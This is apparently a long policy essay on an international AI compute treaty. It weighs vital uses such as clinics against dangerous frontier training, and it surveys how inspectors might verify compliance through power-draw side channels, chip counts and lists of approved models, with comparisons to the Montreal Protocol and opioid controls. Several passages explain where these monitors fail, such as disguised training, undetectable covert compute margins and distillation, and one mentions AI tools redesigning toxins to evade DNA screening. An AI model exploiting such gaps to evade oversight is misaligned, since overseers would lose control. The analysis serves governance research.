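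*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay between closed and open-weight models by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap grows every day until a better open model is released. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may reach a score privately well before they release a model, so the true delay is probably longer.

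Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. A clinic could wait that long without much loss.

Running the model is harder than waiting for it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found that the best open models cost far less to use than closed ones. But Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a common index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A ministry with two servers would therefore have a model further behind than the four-month figure suggests, unless it paid someone else to host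 a better one.

Developers are also under no obligation to keep releasing open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Meta has moved from open models to closed ones, that the maker of Kimi has tightened its licence, and that companies are taking longer to publish weights. RedMonk also judges that open models became good enough for practical work between April and July 2026. If that is right, open models have already passed on most of the benefit of frontier training, and the case for calling the next frontier run a luxury is stronger than it was a year earlier.

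A halt to frontier training would also slow improvement in the open models that poorer countries download. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead. They learn from the leading models' outputs, copy methods that already work, and hire people who know the same ideas.

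Those models exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In Epoch AI's table, training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Under the limit, people could keep the copies they have, but nobody could train a successor with as much compute.

### Medicine and science

Frontier models might still serve a vital interest indirectly, by helping scientists find treatments. In February 2025 Google presented an "AI co-scientist", based on its Gemini model of the time, that generates hypotheses for researchers to test. At Imperial College London it took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group had reached the same answer after years of work but had not yet published it. The demonstration was impressive, but it reproduced an existing finding, and the system had been given the group's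 2023 paper, which contained a strong hint.

Two other results from 2025 concern diseases that poor people get. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to generate millions of possible molecules. They made some of these, and two worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and staphylococcus. A team led by David Baker at the University of Washington designed proteins that block toxins from cobras and their relatives, and the proteins saved mice from lethal doses. Snakebite kills roughly 100,000 people a year, most of them in poor rural areas, and antivenom is expensive and often unavailable.

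Both results came from specialised models much smaller than a frontier chatbot. This supports Anthony Aguirre's argument, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, that people can get almost everything they want from narrow or closely supervised systems, which he calls Tool AI. He would give biologists and doctors powerful tools instead of building a replacement for them. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves room for such tools.

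None of these results had helped a patient when the researchers announced them, and the general model in the Nairobi trial brought patients no clear gain. Defenders of frontier training may well be right that these are early days and that a future model good at every kind of research might find what specialists miss, but that possibility doesn't make the present runs necessities. Companies also have little reason to use such a model for snakebite research, because the victims can't pay.

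### Restricted for danger, not for frivolity

Unlike the drafts, a treaty against luxury uses of compute would classify computing by purpose, and would probably start by restricting the systems that choose advertisements. Scher and colleagues' draft does not restrict advertising that runs on existing models. It would forbid training a general model above 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the model's only purpose were to cure malaria, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

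They want the limits because of the danger, writing that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI causes human extinction. They think governments should not accept a risk of that size. They concede that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and they would consider lifting the limits once researchers had a years-long record of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If they objected to training frontier models as a luxury, a safety record would not be a reason to lift the limits.

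*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". He wants rules that make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Supporters of a cap would say that they too are targeting risky systems, and that the largest new models are the risky ones.

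The luxury argument is weaker here than in the climate case for another reason. Luxury emissions use up a budget that poor people need. The chips required for basic services for 3.8 billion people could repeat the whole Grok 4 run in about sixteen days, so banning one such run would free very little for clinics. (Companies spend more on experiments, but the shortage in poor countries comes mostly from money and location.)

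Need and danger are therefore separate questions, and a use can score high or low on each.

| | Little danger to others | Serious danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a vital interest | An assistant running an existing model where there is no doctor: permit it, and protect it if chips become scarce | A biological design model for a neglected disease: open |
| Serves no vital interest | A horoscope app: leave it alone unless total compute is limited | A frontier run for better office software, whose model could also speed up AI research: restrict it |

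Under Shue's distinction, the clinic has a claim to protection that a treaty council should recognize, while banning the frontier run costs the company profit but deprives no one of a necessity. If frontier training turned out to be safe, the company's run would be just another luxury, like the horoscope app, and the reason for banning it would disappear.

### When a use is both needed and dangerous

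The kind of AI model that designs proteins to block snake toxins can also redesign toxins. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that such tools could redesign known toxins so that many got past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers worked with the suppliers on a patch, but about 3 percent of the most worrying variants still got through.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released with its weights in 2025, raises the same problem on a larger scale. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each treated as one token. Engineers estimate training compute as six operations per weight per token, so Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice Scher and colleagues' limit. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so that it would be less useful for making them. Later in 2025, a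 team at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to design viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked, and a mixture of them overcame resistance in E. coli. Such viruses may one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

A size limit is a poor guide to this danger. The protein tools fall below every threshold in the draft, which is aimed at superintelligence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP on mostly biological data, a threshold a thousand times lower than the one for general models. President Trump has since revoked the order.

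Need alone does not settle the matter, because a designed disease would also threaten vital interests, and it would probably kill the most people among the poor, who have weak health systems. The climate comparison also fails here, because one family's rice field does a small, predictable amount of harm, and a treaty can permit millions of such fields. Misuse of a biological model is improbable, but a single case could cause most of the harm.

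On Shue's later view, the right is to subsistence itself, so patients have a claim to the antivenom but not to the model. This suggests a partial way out. A laboratory in Nairobi could send its target to a guarded facility and get back a protein design without holding the model's weights. That works only if the facility accepts the request and inspectors can tell a harmless target from a harmful one. It would also leave researchers in poorer countries dependent on whoever runs the facility. Without such an arrangement, the choice between certain deaths from snakebite and a small chance of something far worse still depends on probabilities that nobody can currently measure well.

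### Models for languages that companies neglect

Most training is far from the frontier. Three models for under-served languages show how differently the thresholds would treat such training. The figures below are estimates from the six-operations rule, based on the developers' published sizes and assuming one pass through the text.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Under Scher and colleagues' draft |
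|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM (2024), five African languages | Lelapa AI, South Africa | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | No permission needed |
| SEA-LION v3, 9 billion weights, Southeast Asian languages | AI Singapore | 1 × 10²² FLOP, added to Google's Gemma 2 | At the line where oversight begins |
| Apertus (2025), 70 billion weights, over 1,000 languages | Swiss universities and a national computing centre | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

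InkubaLM is so small that sixteen H100s could in principle train it in minutes, but it is too limited to advise a nurse. A clinic could use a model like Apertus, but its training compute is six times over the limit. The smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion weights, took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and would need approval from the inspectors. SEA-LION's developers took a middle course by continuing to train a model that Google had already built.

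This kind of training can be a subsistence use if a health service has no existing model that understands its patients' language and extra training would fix that. The definition also requires using the least compute that does the job, which usually means adapting an existing model, as AI Singapore did. The draft allows ten times as much additional training as SEA-LION needed, and text is probably scarcer than compute.

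Training from scratch usually serves another interest, self-determination. A country may want to decide what its model learns, keep its data at home, and avoid depending on a foreign company that can change its licence. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues support this wish for "AI sovereignty", but warn that it must include control of the hardware and that it feeds the race for chips. Self-determination matters, and it gives poorer countries a reason to object when inspectors from two great powers must approve their training runs. But it is not urgent in the way that treatment is, and richer countries have the same interest, as Apertus shows.

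Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments with high debts have little room for costly AI industrial policies and would do better to help businesses adopt existing AI. A national model that nobody uses would serve neither subsistence nor self-determination.

### What a halt would cost the poor

Some opponents of a slowdown appeal to the interests of poorer people. *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také*, an opinion article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, calls slowing AI unethical because much of the harm would fall on the poorest. It argues for heavy spending on safety so that progress can continue as fast as possible. Its example is the Benin City programme, which schools could keep repeating under most of the proposed caps because the model it uses already exists. *Bridging digital gap to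 be decisive factor in global AI competition*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a World Bank assessment that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The commentary attributes this mostly to cheap open-weight tools and to helping workers do more, not to technology "locked away in a laboratory". Both are better arguments for spreading AI than for training larger models.

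The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more directly for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some great medical advance. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he often favours a short pause just before full deployment. He favours moving faster still when he gives extra weight to the worst off.

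Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". He answers that the choice is lopsided, because almost everyone can still have the benefits later if people wait, but nobody can if they rush and lose control. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime, who are disproportionately poor.

Rough arithmetic shows that the case for a halt depends heavily on how many deaths continued frontier training would prevent. Suppose it would prevent one in ten of the nearly five million deaths of young children each year. A ten-year halt would then result in about five million additional deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Now suppose, closer to Bostrom's picture, that superintelligence would prevent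 nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year from the first day. The same halt would result in 600 million additional deaths and would have to cut the risk by 7.5 points. Scher and colleagues start from a risk of 10 percent and think a halt could last decades. On those assumptions, a halt would easily meet the lower threshold but might not meet the higher one. They would add that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which this arithmetic ignores.

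Which bar applies depends mainly on how much superintelligence would do that existing and narrow AI could not, and how soon poor people would get it. Effective treatment for HIV arrived in rich countries in 1996, and most Africans who needed it waited more than ten years. A delay like that weakens the case for haste on behalf of the poor, because they would face the danger from the first day but get the benefits much later. A halt would not help them by itself, though. Children in Benin City would lose little if companies stopped training larger models, but they would gain nothing unless somebody paid to bring existing models to their schools.

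## Can inspectors tell protected uses from restricted ones?

A treaty that restricts frontier training and protects clinics' use of compute needs inspectors who can tell the two apart. Suppose an inspector visits a data centre in Nairobi where one model helps a nurse asking about a child's rash, a bank clerk rewriting a letter, and a researcher writing code for a new AI system. One chip may process all three requests in the same batch. The inspector can count the chips, measure their electricity use and read the owner's contracts, but can't tell from any of these which computation served the nurse and which served the researcher.

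Reading the text of the requests would help, but it would expose medical notes to the inspector and wouldn't always show what the requests were for. A question about why a bacterium resists an antibiotic could come from a hospital ward, a drug company or a student. The purpose depends on what people do with the answer outside the building.

Inspectors therefore need a feature that they can observe and that usually goes with need or with danger. The table compares six candidates.

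| Where the line falls | What an inspector can observe | What slips through | Whom it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | Declared code and chip time | Ability gained from better algorithms or heavy inference | Developers of models for neglected languages |
| Training or inference | Patterns in a chip's electric current | Dangerous inference | Ministries that fine-tune, and services with unusual patterns |
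| Sector served | Contracts and licences | Other work on a hospital's account | Clinics and schools without the right papers |
| User's country or income | Billing addresses and locations | Dangerous projects in poorer countries | Poor patients in rich countries |
| Model used | Whether answers match those of a listed model | Harmful uses of a listed model | Ministries that have adapted a model |
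| Amount of chips | Sales records, buildings, a count on site | Small sites that nobody declares | National services with many chips |

### Sorting users by sector or country

Dividing uses by sector comes closest to what Shue wanted, because it sorts them by need. Inspectors would have to rely on documents to do this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an AI agreement. Two would make companies that rent out chips check who their customers are, and two would license developers or users. Such checks identify customers but don't show what they use the chips for. A university hospital, for example, treats patients, teaches students and runs a research laboratory, perhaps all on one account.

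Protecting uses by sector also gives people a reason to relabel what they do. If health services had a protected supply of chips during a shortage, the maker of a horoscope app could add a page on sleep and apply as a wellness service. Officials would then ask for more proof, which a company with lawyers can supply more easily than a charity that runs two rural clinics.

A customer's country is easier to observe than its use of compute, since a supplier knows where its customers pay their bills. But an exemption by country would protect an advertising agency in Lagos and not a free clinic in Detroit. It would also encourage companies to move their chips to exempt countries, even though an AI project that might escape control is just as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one.

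### Reading a chip's electricity

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would first establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They can measure the difference because training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which inference does not do, and each update changes the chip's power draw in a recognisable way.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open models, or did non-AI jobs. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

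A 3 percent error rate would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. Suppose ten of its 1,000 chips are training without permission, and the program classifies each chip correctly 97 percent of the time. It would flag nearly all of the ten, but also about 30 of the 990 chips doing permitted work, so about three out of four flagged chips would be false alarms. Repeated readings would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by a permitted service that is merely unusual, because it would look unusual every time.

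*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses counters already in the chips instead of a probe. Its method reached 98 percent across nine types of chip, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). However, software under the owner's control reads those counters, so an inspector has to trust the owner. Both the counter method and the probe method also do worse when someone deliberately disguises training.

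Kimpson tried the opposite approach on one H200. He built his program without any examples of training, using only recordings of the chip processing prompts, generating answers or sitting idle, and it flagged anything that didn't resemble this permitted work. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the training in the test and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was generating answers.

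An alarm in this system means only that the chip is doing something its owner didn't declare. Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A ministry that used its idle chips to process census data without declaring it would set off the same alarm as a secret training run. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an inquiry but don't prove a violation.

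Honest mistakes in the paperwork would have the same effect. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings of permitted work, the program flagged all the prompt-reading. When he recorded only a few minutes of ordinary answering on one day, a similar check flagged 29 percent of the ordinary answering on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to record each service over several visits, and do so again whenever the ministry changed what it ran.

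Gargiulo and Kulp also published a version of their program that had learned to recognise disguised training. On Kimpson's recordings, it classed all of the genuine prompt-reading as training. This error may affect clinics more than most, because a clinical assistant probably reads several times as much text as it writes, since each request includes the patient's notes and the guidelines.

False alarms would also add up. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, but if this rate held, the ministry's sixteen chips would set off about 44 false alarms a day, and the 1,850 chips of a national tutoring service about 5,000.

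### How much a meter can miss

Inspectors might also measure how much computing took place, whatever its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could not rule out on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in its declared mode, because the energy used per operation varies so much. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and restrict how the chips ran, the figure fell to about 6 percent.

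A 6 percent margin matters more at larger sites. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it is the output of about 5,900 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. In the national tutoring service, it is about 270 H100-equivalents, which would need about six weeks to reach the limit. In the ministry's server room, it is one chip, which would need more than thirty years. These figures assume that the A100 result holds for newer chips. The instrument is therefore more than precise enough for the smallest sites but too coarse for the largest.

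### How mature the methods are

The fullest survey of verification is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It describes six layers of checks that could each provide some assurance independently of the others. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

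The methods that rely on people could start soonest, though Baker and colleagues don't know how well these methods would work against a determined state. They think an operator could probably get around the technical methods until research on them advances substantially. They sketch a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or seriously tested.

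The experiments with probes are similarly early. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about four thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. A national service would run several models under loads that change by the hour, and nobody has tested how much more recording work that would take.

Baker and colleagues also restrict their plan to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to keep governments from intruding on smaller uses. Past arms inspections relied on sampling and approximation, which may not distinguish a small violation from noise. The plan, which is the most detailed one for verification, therefore doesn't cover a ministry's server room, though the draft treaty's rules apply once the room has a third server.

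### When inference stops being harmless

Even a perfect test for detecting training would not be enough if inference could be dangerous. Three uses of inference add to the danger that a cap is meant to prevent, unlike a nurse asking a model a question.

Developers can get more out of a model by letting it reason at length, or by having it answer the same question many times and keeping the best result. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing inference, notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. If a clinic's assistant writes 1,500 tokens for a patient, a model that writes a million tokens on one problem writes nearly 700 times as much. A model that inspectors judged safe after testing it with short answers might be more capable than they thought. Because developers can make up for less training with more inference, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*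 (2025) suggests counting inference in any measure of performance.

Inference can also produce training data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a developer could let a model think for a long time to produce high-quality text, then train a new model on that text. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's answers and keeps much of the larger model's ability, so the size of the small model's training run is a poor measure of its capability.

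Finally, models can do AI research. Scher and colleagues worry that AI able to automate its own development would find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. Amodei claims that this automation has begun. If he is right, some inference is as sensitive as training.

All three restricted uses look like inference on a power meter. They differ from a clinic's work mainly in how much computing goes into one task or one customer. Inspectors could separate most clinics from most research projects by recording the length of each answer and the number of requests per customer, without reading the content. They would still misclassify some users. A hard diagnosis may justify a long chain of reasoning, and a pupil whose agent works through twenty steps would look more like a researcher than like a pupil using a chatbot.

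Scher and colleagues concede that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. *Beyond Training* reports that a growing number of researchers think limits on training compute remain useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own.

### A list of permitted models

A treaty could avoid some of this by listing models that anyone may run. Experts can test what a model can do once it exists, but they can't reliably predict this before its training run. The treaty body could list only models that remain far from dangerous even with a great deal of inference. Clinics would lose little, because the evidence from Nairobi suggests that they don't need a better model.

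Inspectors could check the model by re-running a sample of recorded requests and comparing the answers. But the same model doesn't always answer the same request in the same way, because of deliberate randomness, rounding errors and other causes. Baker and colleagues found six such obstacles and think fairly simple methods can remove each one.

A list of approved models doesn't show what people use them for, so a bank or a laboratory could run them too. That matters less if the listed models are too weak to do much harm, whoever uses them. The list is more likely to hurt a ministry that improves its own assistant, because after a day of fine-tuning on malaria guidelines, the assistant no longer matches the listed model. The treaty would need a quick way to register small modifications, or every ministry that adapted a model to its own country would be in breach.

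### How a size limit erodes

The drafts rely most on the size of a training run to draw the line, but better algorithms increase what a run of a given size can achieve each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and others that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

The draft allows training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without approval and bans them from 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, then after four years a 10²² FLOP run would produce what takes 81 times as much today, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A few months later, it would match what a run at the banned level produces today.

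The real pace may be higher. MIRI, which published the draft, writes in a later explanation of its thresholds that the trend in more recent data appears much faster, but it gives no figure. If the number of operations required fell fivefold a year, an unsupervised run would match the banned one in less than three years. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take two years. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress.

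Governments could lower the limits at the same pace to keep the same abilities under supervision. If the limits fell threefold each year, the oversight limit would drop from 10²² FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ in four years. The ministry's one day of fine-tuning, at 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would exceed the limit after about two and a half years and be about six times the limit after four. Adjusting an old model to follow local guidelines would be no more dangerous than before, but the limit would no longer separate the ministry from the projects that oversight was meant for.

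Lower limits also mean more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 have more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these don't specialise in AI, but inspectors would have to find out which do. If the number of chips in a dangerous cluster fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10,000 to 100 in a little over four years.

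Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms and having inspectors check that supervised training uses only approved methods. If that worked, the limits could stay where they are. The restrictions on research would prevent a clinic from getting its answers with less compute, but they would also let the clinic's ministry keep fine-tuning without a permit.

### Counting chips

Only a few factories make chips, so governments can follow new ones from the factory to the buyer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think satellites can reliably find data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents by their cooling equipment, though this rests on one analysis. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the harder it is to tell from a hospital or a supermarket.

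MIRI accepts that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor a limit of sixteen H100s. A rule at that level depends on owners declaring their chips, so it would burden ministries that declare them more than owners who hide theirs.

Counting the chips that work on one job is less useful than counting the chips in a building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate per-job counting as having low feasibility between states, because a government controls how its own work is organised. They also doubt that data traffic inside a server can separate training from inference, since both spread their work over several chips.

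A chip limit also restricts large services that do no harm. The tutoring service for 10 million pupils needs hundreds of times as many chips as the draft allows, though it uses none of them for training.

### What inspection costs a ministry

Health data is the most obvious difficulty. Baker and colleagues would have large operators declare their models, their code, and the models' inputs and outputs, including users' prompts and the answers. In a clinic, those prompts and answers are patients' notes. Re-running a sample of requests would require somebody to store the notes and let an inspector's equipment process them.

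Technical methods can limit the exposure. Some chips offer confidential computing, which lets only an agreed program see the data and releases only its result, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break the current versions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data that doesn't reveal its contents. If a question arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would then need to look at far fewer patients' notes, though the method doesn't settle which work the treaty should allow.

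Honest but inexperienced operators can also look as if they are hiding work. Inspectors can check for hidden work by estimating how long the declared work should have taken and comparing that with how long the chips were busy. But Baker and colleagues write that the share of a chip's capacity that a workload uses ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Suppose inspectors assume 40 percent and the ministry's inexperienced engineers achieve only 10 percent. Inspectors would calculate that the declared work needed only a quarter of the hours the chips were busy, and the other three-quarters would look like hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such operators technical help, perhaps with payment. The help would also make the ministry's service cheaper to run.

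Delays are harder to compensate for. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for clarification first, then investigate, and go as far as imposing a temporary pause or partial penalties. A company can make up for a paused training run the following week, but a health worker whose assistant stops on market day cannot see that day's patients a week later. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that monitoring can work inside known facilities partly because inspectors can cut the power in the worst case, but doing so would also stop the assistant of any clinic that relies on the facility.

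Paperwork, visits and alarms would also take staff time. If they occupied one of the ministry's four engineers full time, a quarter of its technical staff would be working on a treaty aimed at others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as thresholds fall, and they do not analyze legal and sovereignty problems.

### Where the line could go, and who pays for its mistakes

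The number of chips is the most workable first test, because inspectors can count chips without learning how they are used. Below a small threshold, such as the draft's sixteen, owners would register their chips but nobody would monitor their use. Larger public services would run in declared facilities, where inspectors would check that the model is a listed one and monitor how much computing each task uses. They would also test for training and treat a positive result as a reason to ask questions. Officials could still consider sector and country when allocating scarce chips, but inspectors in a data centre can't use those criteria.

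For small sites, the error is tolerable at first. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI thinks someone might notice a run of that length. But after four years of threefold annual progress in algorithms, the same chips could match that run in nine days. The exemption is safe only while limits on research hold or governments keep reviewing the chip threshold, and a lower threshold would no longer exempt the ministry. The exemption also assumes that heavy inference on sixteen chips can't do serious harm, which is true of the listed models but may not be true of every model someone could download.

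Inspectors can stop a harmless service or miss a dangerous one, and a rule that reduces one mistake usually increases the other. At a small site or a public service with a listed model, stopping a harmless service is worse, because patients lose it at once and a missed violation could do little harm. Such a service should keep running while inspectors investigate, and they should need evidence of prohibited training before they shut it down. At a site with 100,000 chips, even a 6 percent error could hide a banned run, so it is reasonable to make the operator prove that its work is permitted and to pause any work it cannot explain.

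Supporters of the cap can object that if the treaty's premise is right, one missed violation could kill everyone, including the patients, and that any exempt category will attract people who want to hide violations. The objection is serious for the national tutoring service, whose margin of error is large enough to matter. Instead of shutting the service down during an investigation, inspectors could slow the links between its chips, with little effect on the tutor.

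Clinics did not create the danger that makes inspection necessary, so they and their ministries should not have to pay for inspections. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a levy on the largest owners could pay for the probes, the repeated visits and an engineer for each small ministry. Without outside funding, a ministry will have to pay from its health budget or give up its own servers and rent from a company that can afford the inspectors.

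## How have earlier control regimes protected essential uses?

Governments have often restricted a dangerous good while trying to protect its essential uses. Examples include ozone-depleting gases, opioids, nuclear technology and, under a short-lived rule that was never enforced, AI chips. Each time, somebody had to decide which uses were essential and how much those uses needed.

### Gases that destroy the ozone layer

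Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard in refrigerators, spray cans and foam until chemists found that they destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts CFCs and similar gases. Under its Article 5, a developing country could delay its cuts for ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs", provided it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled gases per person per year. Americans were using roughly four times that. The parties later tightened the timetable, requiring rich countries to stop making CFCs for ordinary purposes by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

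The treaty doesn't define basic domestic needs. In 1989 the parties agreed only that the phrase did not cover expanding production to export products made with the gases. Nobody checked individual uses, so a wealthy family's refrigerator in Lagos counted the same as a vaccine fridge in a village. Factories in rich countries could also keep making a limited quantity for developing countries after their own deadline. The gap between the two deadlines helped smugglers, who in the mid-1990s brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States and Europe, partly from countries where production was still legal.

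Rich countries could apply for exemptions after 1996, but they had to pass a test. The parties adopted the test in 1992, and the United Nations Environment Programme published it in *Decision IV/25*. The first two conditions in the table define an essential use, and the other two determine whether anyone may produce more of the gas for it. The right-hand column applies all four conditions to the imaginary country's tutoring service for 10 million pupils.

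| Condition | The AI tutor |
|---|---|
| The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual aspects | Passes, since schooling is critical |
| No available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for the environment and health | Fails where schools have enough teachers or can afford adaptive software, and may pass elsewhere |
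| Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions from it | Passes only with a modest text service, perhaps 185 chips instead of 1,850 |
| Existing stocks, banked or recycled, cannot supply enough of sufficient quality, bearing in mind developing countries' need for the substance | Probably fails for training a new model, and for chips depends on spare capacity elsewhere |

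The condition about society is broad enough to cover the tutor without settling whether education is a vital interest, so it is closer to the decency-based view than to the survival-based one. The condition about alternatives is harder, and the answer would differ between districts of the same country. The condition about stocks suits AI models unusually well, because using a published model does not deplete it. A ministry that wanted to train a new tutor would have to explain why no existing open model would do.

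Under the Montreal Protocol, each country had to nominate its essential uses at least nine months before the annual meeting of the parties (six months for halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers). A panel of technical experts then recommended how much gas each use needed and for how long. The parties decided together, and in later reports the experts considered which uses should no longer count as essential. In 1993 the parties refused to allow any new halon production for essential uses in rich countries, because stocks and substitutes were sufficient. Most CFC approvals were for asthma inhalers. Manufacturers developed inhalers that used other gases, and by 2014 only China and Russia still needed the exemption, for a few hundred tonnes. American patients paid for part of the change, since the new inhalers were under patent and cost much more than the old generic ones.

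Preparing a dossier like this would be a lot of work for a ministry with four engineers. But the last clause of the decision exempted developing countries from the test until their own phase-out dates. If a compute treaty followed the same order, a company in California would have to justify its use years before a school system in Nigeria did.

The parties used a looser test for methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use to kill pests in the soil. From 2005, rich countries could keep using it for "critical uses" if growers had no feasible alternative and losing it would cause significant market disruption, so lost sales were now a reason for an exemption. American growers of tomatoes, strawberries and other crops got permission to use roughly 9,500 tonnes in 2005, more than a third of what the country had used in 1991. The amount then shrank almost every year, and the American exemption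 ended after 2016.

A separate exemption in the *Montreal Protocol* still lets countries use methyl bromide to fumigate goods in quarantine or before shipping, with no limit on the amount and no end date. This use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year and now makes up nearly all the methyl bromide use that countries report.

According to UNEP's record of the 2013 meeting, all 183 countries that had reported their data were in full compliance, but governments supply these data themselves. Around that time, factories in eastern China began illegally making one of the banned CFCs. Scientists discovered this only because monitoring stations found more of the gas in the air than the reported data could account for, and a small, undeclared cluster of chips leaves no comparable trace.

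### Morphine

Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, governments restrict opioids to medical and scientific use. Each year, every government sends the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of thirteen experts, an estimate of how much of each drug its patients will need. The board can question an estimate, and it sets one for any country that sends none. A country may not import or make more than its estimate, but it can ask to raise the figure during the year. The convention therefore defines need for every country, which no draft AI treaty does.

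Poorer countries still get very few medical opioids. Morphine is fairly cheap and has been on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines since 1977. According to The News' *Unequal global distribution of morphine poses obstacle to serious medical needs*, the WHO found that median morphine consumption was between 5 and 63 times higher in high-income countries than in poorer ones, depending on the group. *Opioids for Medical Use*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, has a more recent comparison that covers all medical opioids. Between 2015 and 2024, the amount available per person rose by 263 percent in low- and middle-income countries, but it was still less than 6 percent of the level in high-income countries.

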